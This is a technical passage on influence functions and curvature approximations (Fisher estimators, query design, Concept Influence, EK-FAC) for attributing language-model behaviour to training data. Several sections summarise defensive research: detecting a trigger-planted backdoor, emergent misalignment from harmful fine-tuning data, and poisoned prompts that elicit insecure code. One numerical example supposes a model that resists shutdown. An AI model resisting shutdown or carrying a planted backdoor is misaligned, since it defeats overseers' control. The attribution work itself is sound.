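where ∂ᵢ²hₐ is a second derivative. This estimator has no variance where the logits are a linear function of the parameter, as they are for the weights of the final layer. However, it requires second derivatives of the network, it can produce negative curvature, and it is not valid for networks with ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero.

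Both variances fall in proportion to 1/N, so halving the typical error requires four times as many labels. In a 2021 experiment, Soen and Sun trained a small convolutional network to classify handwritten digits with 99 per cent accuracy. Its predictions were nearly certain for most images, so the variance of the estimated Fisher was close to zero. The relative error can still be large, because the Fisher value also approaches zero as the predictions become certain.

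Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, measured the variance of both estimators over 20 epochs of training a four-layer network on the same digits, using 5,000 sampled labels for one test image. The estimator based on gradients had the lower variance in the first three layers. Its variance was highest in the last layer, where the estimator based on second derivatives had none. They concluded that using the same estimator throughout a network is often a poor choice. They also derived upper bounds on the variance that take less computation, but in the first layer the bound for the gradient estimator was about 50 times the actual variance. These networks had only ten possible outputs, so the results provide little evidence about the size of the variance in a language model.

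The 2024 paper also separates the randomness of the labels from that of the contexts. With M randomly chosen contexts and N labels in each, the variance of the estimate is

(1/M) Var[F(x)] + (1/M) E[V(x)]

where F(x) is the exact Fisher value in context x and V(x) is the variance from sampling N labels there. More labels per context reduce only the second term, whereas more contexts reduce both.

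If a token has probability 0.01 in half of the contexts and 0.5 in the other half, the Fisher values for its logit are 0.0099 and 0.25, with an average of 0.130. With 1,000 labels in total, the standard deviation of the estimate is 3.4 per cent of that average when each label comes from a different context, and 9.4 per cent when ten labels come from each of 100 contexts. If computing gradients takes most of the compute, it is better to compute them for new text than for more labels on the same text.

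This is why one label per position can work for the Fisher matrix in parameter space, even though the example required 9,700 draws. If a parameter affects a 1 per cent token in the same way in a million contexts, sampling one label in each reduces the relative error to about 1 per cent. If a parameter matters in only a hundred contexts, its estimated curvature may be far too high or far too low. Sensitivity analysis of a single prompt cannot average over contexts, but it can use the model's exact probabilities instead of sampling, provided it includes the rare tokens.

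### The objection to the empirical Fisher

Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher approaches the true Fisher only if the model can represent the true distribution of outputs in every context and there is enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to find the parameters that do so. They say that being near a minimum of the loss is not sufficient, in reply to advocates of the empirical Fisher who argue that it approaches the true Fisher once the model fits the data well.

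The bias is easy to calculate for a single logit. Let q be the frequency with which the token follows a context in the data, and p the probability the model gives it. The empirical Fisher then has the expected value

q(1 − q) + (q − p)²

This is a special case of a decomposition by Soen and Sun. The first term is the variance of the labels in the data, and the second is the squared error of the model's prediction. The sum equals p(1 − p) when q = p.

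A model can be well calibrated overall, so that tokens predicted at 1 per cent occur 1 per cent of the time, without q = p in each context. Suppose that the model always gives a token probability 0.01, but the token never occurs in half of the contexts and occurs 2 per cent of the time in the rest. The empirical Fisher averages 0.0001 in the first half and 0.0197 in the second, while the true Fisher is 0.0099 in both. A parameter that affects all contexts equally gets the right average, but one that affects only the first half gets 1/99 of the true value, and one that affects only the second half gets about twice the true value. These errors could change the ranking of influence scores.

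A network that has memorised its training labels has tiny gradients on them, so the empirical Fisher nearly vanishes. If there are two possible tokens and the model gives the correct one probability 0.999, the exact Fisher value is 0.000999, but the empirical value is 0.000001, about a thousand times smaller. This problem is more likely after many passes over a small fine-tuning set than after one pass over a large body of text, when the model remains uncertain about most tokens.

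Kunstner and colleagues used logistic regression to demonstrate the first problem. The empirical Fisher approximated the true Fisher well at the minimum when the data satisfied the model's assumptions, but could be badly wrong when they did not, even with a large sample. Yet the classifiers were more accurate on the data that violated the assumptions (at least 85 per cent) than on the data that satisfied them (73 per cent), so high accuracy is not evidence that the empirical Fisher is close to the true one.

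They also compared the empirical and true Fisher matrices in optimisation, where the gradient is multiplied by the inverse of the matrix to choose each training step. On a regression task with Boston housing data, the steps from the two matrices sometimes pointed in almost opposite directions. Influence functions multiply a gradient by the same kind of inverse, so a comparable distortion could reverse the sign of a score. However, the worst distortions arose far from the minimum, and influence calculations normally use a trained model.

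Optimisers based on the empirical Fisher often work well, and Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the matrix may help by shrinking steps in directions where the gradient is noisy, rather than by measuring curvature. That benefit would not carry over to an influence formula, which needs the curvature. The empirical Fisher is still widely used. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) introduces it alongside the GGN and the Fisher as a common approximation of the Hessian. Lev and Wilson note that many influence methods rely on it exclusively, although it is known to perform poorly in several settings.

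### Sampling labels or whole continuations

In a text of T tokens, there are two ways to draw the model's outputs. Token-level sampling starts with a real text and runs the model over it once, which gives a distribution for the next token at every position. It then draws one label from each distribution and computes the gradient as if those labels were the correct answers. The model never reads the labels. If the text begins "The capital of France is Paris" and the label drawn after "The" is "dog", the next prediction still follows "The capital". The expected result is

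Σₜ F(x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

averaged over real texts x, where F is the exact Fisher for the next token after a given prefix.

Sequence-level sampling draws a token, appends it to the prefix and draws the next one from the new distribution, until there is a whole continuation. The expected result has the same form,

Σₜ F(y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

but the average is over texts y that the model wrote. This is the Fisher matrix of the distribution over whole texts, and it measures how much that distribution changes when the parameters move.

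The two matrices can be quite different. Suppose the two kinds of context from before, in which a token has probability 0.01 or 0.5, occur equally often in real text. The token-level Fisher value for the token's logit is then 0.130. If 99 per cent of the contexts in the model's own writing are of the first kind, the sequence-level value is 0.0123, less than a tenth as large. Drawing more samples does not close this gap, because the two estimates are unbiased for different matrices.

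Influence functions on ordinary training text should use token-level sampling, because the training loss scores each token after a real prefix and its GGN therefore averages over real prefixes too. Sequence-level sampling suits questions about how changing the parameters would affect the texts a model generates. It is slower because the model has to produce the tokens one after another. A hybrid that samples whole answers to real prompts agrees with the token-level method on the first token of each answer but can differ on later tokens. Sampling the answer to be explained is a separate choice, which affects the query gradient but not the curvature matrix.

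### Cross-terms between positions

An ordinary backward pass over a text returns the gradient of the total loss, not a separate gradient for the loss at each position. With gₜ for the gradient of the log-probability of the label at position t, and G for the sum g₁ + … + g_T, the outer product is

G Gᵀ = Σₜ gₜ gₜᵀ + Σ gₛ gₜᵀ, with the second sum over all pairs s ≠ t

The first sum is the desired estimate. The second consists of cross-terms between positions, which are absent from the Fisher formulas above.

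When the labels are sampled from the model, the cross-terms gₛ gₜᵀ are zero on average, because ∇log p(y) averages to zero under the model's own probabilities at every position. In token-level sampling, the labels are independent given the text, so the average of gₛ gₜᵀ is the product of two zero averages. In sequence-level sampling, the later token depends on the earlier one. But if s comes before t, fixing all the tokens before position t also fixes gₛ, and gₜ still averages to zero, so the product does too.

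The cross-terms do not vanish in a finite sample, however, and they can dominate the noise. Consider a text with 1,000 positions, and a parameter that raises the logit of a 1 per cent token by the same amount at each of them. The exact Fisher value for the text is 1,000 × 0.0099, or 9.9. One draw of all the labels gives these results:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Square the gradient at each position, then add | 9.9 | 3.1 |
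| Add the gradients, then square the total | 9.9 | 14.3 |

Squaring the total gradient adds a variance of 2T(T − 1)(0.0099)², which grows with the square of the text's length. The relative error therefore stays above 140 per cent however long the text is, whereas the relative error from squaring each token's gradient separately shrinks as the text gets longer. But computing the gradients separately would take 1,000 backward passes. The same number of passes would allow 1,000 fresh draws of all the labels, and averaging the squared total gradient over those draws would reduce the standard deviation to 0.45. Summed gradients are therefore the better use of computation in this example, even though the cross-terms make each draw noisier.

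With dataset labels, the average of gₜ after a given prefix is Jₜᵀ(qₜ − pₜ), where Jₜ is the Jacobian of the logits at that position, qₜ contains the true frequencies of the next token and pₜ the model's probabilities. This average is in general zero only if the model predicts the true frequencies. Otherwise the cross-terms between positions can add up instead of cancelling. If the 1 per cent token never occurs in the text of 1,000 tokens, for example, each gradient is −0.01. Summing the squared gradients gives 0.1, about a hundredth of the true value of 9.9. Squaring the summed gradient of −10 gives 100, about ten times the true value. The error of an empirical Fisher therefore depends on whether it is computed from the gradients of individual tokens or of whole passages.

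### Labels in current software and the Pythia-2.8B result

For K-FAC, curvlinops lets users choose between the exact Fisher, sampled labels and dataset labels. By default, it draws one label per data point from the model and uses the same random seed on every run. Repeated runs therefore draw the same labels, so agreement between them does not show that one label per data point is enough.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training-data attribution that includes K-FAC, EK-FAC and TrackStar, which uses an empirical Fisher. The library's documentation page *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* lists the plain second moment of the gradients as "autocorrelation", separately from K-FAC and EK-FAC, which avoids implying that the matrix is a sampled Fisher.

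There is little evidence on how much the choice of labels matters in language models. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared attribution scores with the results of 400 retraining runs. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184, each with a margin of error of about 0.015. But TrackStar also compresses the gradients, rescales them with statistics from the optimiser, and uses a curvature matrix with a different structure, so the result does not show that dataset labels are worse. Quirke and colleagues consider the lower score consistent with the compression. A fair test would run EK-FAC twice on the same model and data, changing only the source of the labels.

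Kreer and colleagues may have encountered label noise in Pythia-2.8B. They ranked 400 training sequences by their influence on a passage in which an AI assistant describes its objective function. The top sequences made little sense to a human reader with either EK-FAC or their Bayesian method. They suggest three possible reasons: the model was fairly small, there were only 400 sequences to choose from, and their EK-FAC software could score only the completion as a whole.

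They also report that repeating the EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results, "probably" because the Fisher matrix depends on labels sampled from the model. This is plausible, since the sampled labels could change between runs while the passage under study did not. But they did not test the explanation, and it would account only for the differences between runs, not for the puzzling content of the rankings, which the Bayesian method shared. Other random steps, such as the choice of text for fitting the matrix, could also make the runs differ. To test the explanation, one could keep that text fixed, refit EK-FAC with several independent sets of labels, and check whether the rankings converge as the number of labels per position grows.

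## Choosing and sampling the output to be explained

The query gradient in an influence score depends on the output one chooses to explain. A language model can answer a prompt in thousands of ways, but most influence studies explain a single answer. The resulting ranking of training examples may then depend more on that answer's wording than on the behaviour of interest.

### Three kinds of query

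A text query, which Grosse and colleagues used, is the log-probability of one given answer y to a prompt x, log p(y | x, θ).

A rate query is the probability that an answer shows some behaviour, whatever its wording. If B is the set of all answers that show it, the rate is

R(θ) = Σ p(y | x, θ), summed over the answers y in B

*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), a paper on attribution in reinforcement learning, takes the expected reward over sampled runs as its ideal target. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, this target is the success rate.

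A concept query is the strength of a representation inside the network:

f_v(θ) = vᵀ a(x, θ)

Here a contains the activations at one layer, and v is a direction in that layer that stands for a concept such as flattery.

Suppose a model resists shutdown in 1 per cent of its answers, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings. One training document doubles the probability of a single wording and leaves the others unchanged. This raises the text query for that wording by 0.69, but the rate only from 1 to 1.001 per cent. Another document makes every wording 10 per cent more likely, which raises the text query by only 0.10 but the rate to 1.1 per cent. The text query therefore ranks the first document higher, while the rate query ranks the second higher. A concept query can disagree with both, since a model that summarises a thriller may represent threats strongly without making any.

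### The gradient of a behaviour rate

Summing over every possible answer is impossible, but sampling gives an estimate of the gradient. Since ∇p equals p ∇log p,

∇R = Σ p(y) ∇log p(y), summed over y in B

Dividing by R gives

∇log R = Σ [p(y) / R] ∇log p(y), summed over y in B

Dividing p(y) by the rate R gives the probability of answer y among the answers that show the behaviour. The gradient of log R is therefore the average gradient of log p(y) over sampled answers that show it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for answers that a checker marks as correct, and *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses the same identity to write the gradient of an outcome's probability as that probability times an average direction. Either a person or a program can judge which answers show the behaviour, because the calculation doesn't require differentiating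 the judgments.

An influence score is linear in the query gradient, so a document's influence on log R is the average of its influences on the individual answers in B. A single answer drawn at random from B gives an unbiased estimate of that average. The estimate is biased if the answer is chosen because it is especially striking, or if it is generated at a different temperature than the rate is defined at (temperature controls how random the sampling is).

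With several prompts, one must also choose whether to average the rates or their logarithms. If a behaviour occurs in 50 per cent of answers to one prompt and 1 per cent of answers to another, the gradient of the average rate gives the first prompt's average direction fifty times the weight of the second's. The gradient of the average log rate weights them equally. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this difference to the factor 1/R, which gives more weight to prompts on which success is rare.

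### Sampling a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of answers

If 1 per cent of answers show the behaviour, collecting 50 of them takes 5,000 generations on average, with a standard deviation of about 700. A 95 per cent chance of getting at least 50 requires about 6,200 generations.

The error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. Suppose a document's true influence on the log rate is 2 units, and its scores for individual answers scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are roughly normal, the results are as follows.

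| Answers showing the behaviour | Expected generations | Standard error | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 42% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 26% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 8% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 0.7 | 0.2% |

With one answer, the sign of the score is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With fifty, the sign is usually right, but the error is still 70 per cent of the effect. Reducing the error to 10 per cent would take 2,500 cases, or about 250,000 generations. Extra answers do not require extra passes over the training set, because one can average the query gradients before comparing them with the training data.

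A fixed number of generations may contain no examples of the behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* sets the estimate to zero in that case, which on average scales it down by a factor of 1 − (1 − R)ᴺ, where R is the rate of the behaviour and N is the number of generations. For a rate of 1 per cent and 50 generations, the factor is 0.39. This does not affect the ranking of training documents for a single prompt, because the factor is the same for every document. However, an average over prompts gives too little weight to those on which the behaviour is rarest.

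Mistakes by the judge cause a bias that more sampling cannot remove. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 1 per cent of answers, and the judge flags every true case but also 1 per cent of the other answers. About half of the flagged answers will then be false positives, and the average gradient will reflect both the behaviour and whatever caused the judge's mistakes.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) gives an example of how much results can vary between samples. Nautiyal trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, first on supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning, to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Nautiyal then tested whether a gradient method ranked sampled answers containing "QZXBT" above those without it. For one trained model, it did so in 62 per cent of pairs, but a fresh set of answers from the same model gave 53 per cent, which was not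 clearly better than chance. The query was fixed and the sampled answers were the items being ranked, so the variation came from the answers' gradients and not from the choice of query.

### How wording affects the score

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If three tokens out of a hundred express the behaviour, a training document can score highly by making any of the other 97 more likely. The gradients of tokens unrelated to the behaviour do not cancel in a single answer, but in a rate query they average to zero over many sampled answers, as the cross-terms between positions do for sampled labels.

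The format of an answer can affect its gradient more than the content does. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) put the questions of five benchmarks into seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data. They compared the gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and corrected it for noise in the individual gradients. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same format had a similarity of about 0.4, while gradients from the same questions in different classes of format had a similarity of about 0. This held for eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues used no curvature matrix, so the figures may not carry over to EK-FAC scores.

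A hand-written query can also put the behaviour in the wrong context. Nautiyal built one query by placing the planted word "QZXBT" at the start of a reply and another from the places where the word occurred in the model's own answers. Across three training runs, the word's gradient had cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.30 with the query from the model's answers, and of −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 with the hand-written query.

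### Contrastive queries

A contrastive query compares a right and a wrong version of the same text:

m(θ) = log p(y⁺ | θ) − log p(y⁻ | θ)

A document's contrastive score is its influence on the log-probability of the right version of an output minus its influence on that of the wrong version. A document that raises both log-probabilities by 0.5 scores zero. Another that raises the log-probability of the right version by 0.1 and lowers that of the wrong version by 0.1 scores 0.2, although a query on the right version alone would rank it below the first document.

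A rate query contains a similar contrast. Because ∇log p averages to zero over all answers, the gradient of the log odds, log[R/(1 − R)], equals the average of ∇log p over answers that show the behaviour minus its average over answers that do not. A matched pair replaces these two large samples with two texts, which removes much of the noise but covers only one way of being right and one way of being wrong.

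Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, used contrasts to find faulty training data. They inserted errors into a set of news summaries, for example by changing "London" to "Belfast", and paired the trained model's mistakes with corrected versions. Their full method scored 96.4 at finding the inserted errors, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, compared with 17.7 without the contrast. They estimated influence from a few gradient steps instead of an inverse curvature matrix, so the size of the gain may differ for EK-FAC.

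*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) uses contrastive queries with EK-FAC to investigate which training sentences teach a model a grammatical rule without being direct examples of it. One pair consists of "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". The model reads from left to right, so the probabilities of the words before the pronoun are the same in both versions and cancel exactly.

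Dai and colleagues used the loss −log σ(m) as the query, where m is the margin by which the model prefers the right version and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). They did not use accuracy on such pairs because it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The gradient of the loss weights each pair by σ(−m), which is 0.5 at m = 0 but only 0.007 at m = 5, so the query mostly reflects pairs where the model does not strongly prefer the right version. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they drew 500 pairs and averaged the loss over the 307 to 462 that remained after exclusions.

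They ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences for five 67-million-parameter models, filtered out direct examples of the rule, and removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences. For every phenomenon and model, retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy on new pairs more than retraining without random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the queries lowered accuracy less, so word overlap cannot explain the result. The effect was also specific to each phenomenon, since removing the sentences selected for a different one lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

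However, the new pairs came from the same templates as the queries, and the largest drops were generally in phenomena the models had barely learned. Dai and colleagues note that, for these phenomena, the removal may have changed preferences about the templates rather than about grammar. They did not repeat the experiment with only the correct sentences as queries, so the experiment does not measure how much the contrast contributed.

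Sindlinger and colleagues compared rankings based on a contrast with rankings based on the correct text alone. The contrast was essential for reflexive pronouns and for words like "anymore" that normally need a negation. For two other grammatical phenomena and for facts, the correct text alone gave a fairly similar ranking. A contrast also keeps every difference between the two versions, intended or not. They point out that with "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", a keyword search compares only the two country names, so a sentence that mentions France but not Paris scores about as well as one that links the two.

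### Concept Influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output in the query with an internal concept. With the sign convention used so far, their score is

concept influence of z on v = −∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Their published formula omits the minus sign. The direction v can come from a linear probe, which separates activations that express a concept from those that do not. It can also be a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. By the chain rule, the query gradient is J(x)ᵀv, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the activations with respect to the parameters. Although v is the same for every text, J(x) depends on x, so the wording of x still affects the score.

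Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four data sets, one each of extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic, with half of each data set harmless. They sampled answers from the fine-tuned model, and another language model rated them from 0 to 100 for traits such as "evil". For the queries, they used either the gradient of the highest-scoring answer or the average gradient of the top five. Because this selects the most extreme answers, it does not estimate the gradient of how often the trait appears. Using five answers instead of one made little difference.

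Kowal and colleagues then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring training examples and retrained. On Qwen, Concept Influence changed the "evil" score more than ordinary influence functions did on all four data sets. With insecure code, training on the full set gave a score of about 1, while they report about 10 for a subset selected by influence. Since half of each data set was harmful, the task was much easier than finding a few bad documents in a pretraining corpus.

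They also used a sparse autoencoder to group the training examples by the features they activate. For an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law, ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence favoured groups about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

In a smaller experiment, they trained a model with 33 million parameters to produce malicious text whenever a trigger appeared. Without using knowledge of the trigger, they looked for features that the training had created and computed Concept Influence for them. The scores separated the malicious training examples from the rest with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect.

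### Probes as first-order approximations

Concept Influence is as slow as ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues argue that two much faster methods are first-order approximations of it, and derive them by simplifying the formula step by step. Replacing H with the identity matrix gives

−vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ ∇ₐL(z)

where ∇ₐL is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Replacing J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity as well leaves −vᵀ∇ₐL(z), which measures whether a training step on z would push the activations towards v. They then approximate this push by the difference between the activations on the training answer y and on the model's own answer y′ to the same prompt:

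projection difference = vᵀ[a(y) − a(y′)]

Dropping the model's own answer gives the simplest method, the vector filter, vᵀa(y).

Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence (excluding the time to compute the inverse Hessian), 142 seconds with the projection difference, and 57 seconds with the vector filter. But the derivation gives no bound on the error. Neither matrix is generally close to the identity, and J(x)J(z)ᵀ captures whether the query and the training example depend on the same parameters. The "first-order approximation" is a chain of simplifications with no small quantity that controls the error.

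The experiments are consistent with this interpretation. The fast methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the faulty arithmetic. On OpenAssistant, a set of real conversations, the vector filter did best. The model trained on the 5 per cent of examples it rated safest had an "evil" score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on the full set, and both scored 67 for following instructions.

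### When the direction misrepresents the concept

A probe trained on cruel and kind answers may partly detect swearing. Suppose u is the true direction of the concept, w is an unrelated direction at right angles to it, and φ is the angle between the probe and u. Then v = cos φ · u + sin φ · w, and because Concept Influence is linear in v,

score for v = cos φ · (score for u) + sin φ · (score for w)

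If a probe's cosine with the concept direction u is 0.8, its weight on the unrelated direction w is 0.6. If document A scores 1 for u and 0 for w, while document B scores 0.2 for u and 2 for w, the probe gives A 0.80 and B 1.36. B ranks first, although A has five times the influence on the concept. Sampling more answers or using a better curvature matrix would not correct this bias. A sparse-autoencoder feature that covers only part of a concept causes a different bias, giving scores that are too low to documents from which the model learns the missing part.

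Even a perfect direction measures a representation, not how the model uses it. The retraining experiments partly address this because the judge rated the retrained model's answers without using the probe. They support the directions used for "evil" and sycophancy in those models, but each new probe or feature needs its own test.

### Random decoding in the study of contaminated code prompts

Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, build random decoding into the definition of their score. Their method, CodeSIFT, looks for batches of prompts that lead a model to write insecure code. The score of a prompt x is

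E[ε ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(y)‖], averaged over answers y sampled from the model

The score is the average size of the parameter change that would result from adding the model's own answer to the training data with weight ε. Because it involves no query, a high score means that the answers are unusual for the model, not that they promote a particular behaviour. A statistical test then compares the average score of a batch with that of known harmless prompts.

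Quinzan and colleagues sampled 25 answers per prompt and tested three code models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On prompts about authentication, the method separated contaminated from clean batches almost perfectly once 40 to 50 per cent of the prompts were malicious. On prompts about cloud infrastructure, the area under the ROC curve peaked between 0.88 and 0.98 depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

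In experiments by Quinzan and colleagues, five answers per prompt worked about as well as 25, whereas larger batches improved the results considerably. This would be expected if much of the variation is between prompts. If the variance between prompts equals the variance between answers to one prompt, the average over 30 prompts has a standard error of 0.20 with five answers each and 0.19 with 25, in units of the standard deviation between prompts. The result may not hold for rare behaviour, because Quinzan and colleagues had checked that their malicious prompts elicited insecure code. If a prompt elicits it in only 1 per cent of answers, 25 samples will contain no insecure answer 78 per cent of the time.

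## Approximating and inverting the curvature matrix

EK-FAC makes influence calculations feasible for language models by leaving out most of the curvature matrix, which causes a bias that more data cannot remove. Inverting this approximation adds more error because it magnifies noise where the curvature is low.

### From the Hessian to the GGN

Let u stand for the network's outputs, which in a language model are the logits. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the average loss over N training examples is

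H = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀBᵢJᵢ + (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ eᵢₖ ∇²uᵢₖ

Here Jᵢ is the Jacobian of the outputs on example i with respect to the parameters. Bᵢ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs, which equals diag(p) − ppᵀ for softmax with cross-entropy. eᵢₖ is the prediction error on output k, and ∇²uᵢₖ is the Hessian of that output with respect to the parameters. The GGN keeps the sum containing Bᵢ and discards the residual, which is the sum containing the errors.

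The residual is zero if the outputs are linear in the parameters, and Hong and colleagues note that very wide networks come close to this. It is also zero if the prediction errors are zero, which a language model can't achieve because text is never fully predictable. But in a context where the model's probabilities match the true next-token frequencies, the errors average to zero over many texts, and so does their contribution to the residual.

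In networks with ReLU activations, the residual's entries within each layer are zero. For the two-layer network u = w₂ ReLU(w₁x), the second derivative with respect to either weight alone is zero, but the mixed derivative equals x when the unit is active. In ReLU networks, replacing the Hessian with the GGN therefore changes only the entries that link different layers, which EK-FAC discards anyway.

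Because the residual can have negative curvature, dropping it guarantees that the damped matrix has an inverse. Dropping it also removes information about the loss. Grosse and colleagues point out that the GGN cannot represent learning that needs coordinated changes in several weight matrices, such as the formation of induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text.

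### Separate blocks for each layer

The GGN contains a block for every pair of layers i and j:

Gᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ Jᵢ(xₖ)ᵀ Bₖ Jⱼ(xₖ)

where Jᵢ(xₖ) now contains the derivatives with respect to the parameters of layer i only. The block-diagonal approximation sets Gᵢⱼ to zero unless i equals j. One can then invert each layer's block separately, which takes far less computation than inverting the whole matrix.

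The approximation is exact if changes in one layer affect the outputs in directions unrelated to those of every other layer, with Bₖ as the measure of relatedness. Suppose instead that two layers have one parameter each and that the GGN is

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Layer 2 | 0.9 | 1 |

The curvature is 1.9 when the two parameters rise together and 0.1 when one rises as the other falls. Setting the off-diagonal entries to zero makes it 1 in both cases. Before damping, this makes influence through opposite changes ten times too small and influence through joint changes almost twice as large as it should be.

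Theoretical support for treating the blocks separately comes mainly from networks with a single hidden layer. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that, at random initialisation, the off-diagonal blocks become negligible relative to the diagonal ones as the number of possible outputs grows. This is encouraging for language models, which have tens of thousands of possible outputs, but trained transformers have many layers and their weights are no longer random.

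*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) restricts the matrix even further, to the parameters of a single component such as one attention head. Inverting only that block estimates how the component would change if every other parameter stayed fixed. In the two-parameter example, this gives 1 for the first layer, while the corresponding entry of the full inverse is 5.3. The scores can still be useful for ranking. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, removing the highest-scoring training samples (at most 10 per cent) delayed the formation of the heads under study, while removing random samples had almost no effect.

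### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Even one layer's block is too large to store. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 40,000 outputs has 400 million weights, so its block has 1.6 × 10¹⁷ entries. K-FAC gets around this by using the structure of the gradient. A layer multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W to give s = Wa. If d is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to s, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product daᵀ. The exact block is therefore

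G_ℓ = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ddᵀ]

The Kronecker product ⊗ replaces each entry of the matrix on its left with that entry times the whole matrix on its right. K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

G_ℓ ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ddᵀ] = A ⊗ S

In the example, A and S have 1.7 billion entries between them, and inverting A ⊗ S only requires inverting A and S.

K-FAC is exact if the activations and the gradients are independent, but it ignores any tendency for large activations to coincide with large gradients. Suppose an input activation a and a gradient d are both 1 in the same 1 per cent of contexts and zero otherwise. The true curvature for the weight is the average of a²d², which is 0.01, but K-FAC multiplies the separate averages of a² and d² and gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Its influence score for that weight is therefore a hundred times too large before damping. If d is instead 1 exactly when the input is inactive,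 the true curvature is zero and K-FAC gives 0.0099.

EK-FAC corrects these values. Let Q_A and Q_S contain the eigenvectors of A and S, i.e. their principal directions. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S are the columns of Q = Q_A ⊗ Q_S, and K-FAC takes the curvature along each column to be the product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one from the gradients g:

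G_ℓ ≈ QΛQᵀ, where Λᵢᵢ = E[(Qᵀg)ᵢ²]

With a single weight, there is only one direction, so EK-FAC gives the correct value in both examples above. In general, it is exact when the columns of Q are the true principal directions of the block.

EK-FAC can miss flat directions. Take a layer with one output and two inputs, where a₁ is 1 or −1 and a₂ is 2 or −2, independently and with equal probability. Let d be 1 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. The inputs are uncorrelated, so the principal directions of A are the two coordinate axes, and EK-FAC correctly measures curvatures of 0.5 and 2 along them. But whenever d is 1, a₂ is twice a₁, so the true curvature in the direction (2, −1) is zero. EK-FAC gives 0.8 there, so it misses the direction in which an example could move the weights most easily.

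### How Grosse and colleagues fitted and checked EK-FAC

The EK-FAC calculation has five steps:

1. Run the model over a sample of text. At each position, draw a token from the model's own distribution and propagate the gradient of its log-probability back through the network. For each layer, average aaᵀ to obtain A and ddᵀ to obtain S.
2. Compute the eigenvectors Q_A and Q_S.
3. Run the model over text again. Write each gradient for the layer as a matrix D, compute Q_SᵀDQ_A, square every entry and average the results. This gives one curvature value for each direction.
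4. For each query, write the layer's gradient as a matrix V and compute Q_SᵀVQ_A. Divide each entry by the matching curvature value plus λ, then rotate the result back by multiplying by Q_S on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right.
5. Take the dot product of the result with the gradient of each candidate training text, and add up the layers.

Steps 1 to 3 need to be done only once per model. K-FAC omits step 3, which requires one extra pass over the data in EK-FAC, as Sindlinger and colleagues note.

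A transformer needs one adjustment because it applies the same weights at every position, so the gradient for a layer is a sum of products daᵀ over positions. These products can be correlated because attention carries the gradient from one prediction back to many earlier positions. In a text of T tokens, the curvature would be T times that of a single position if the products were independent, but T² times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues fitted A and S as if the positions were independent, then used the full summed gradients in step 3. This makes the curvature along each chosen direction correct on average, but the approximation still omits correlations between directions.

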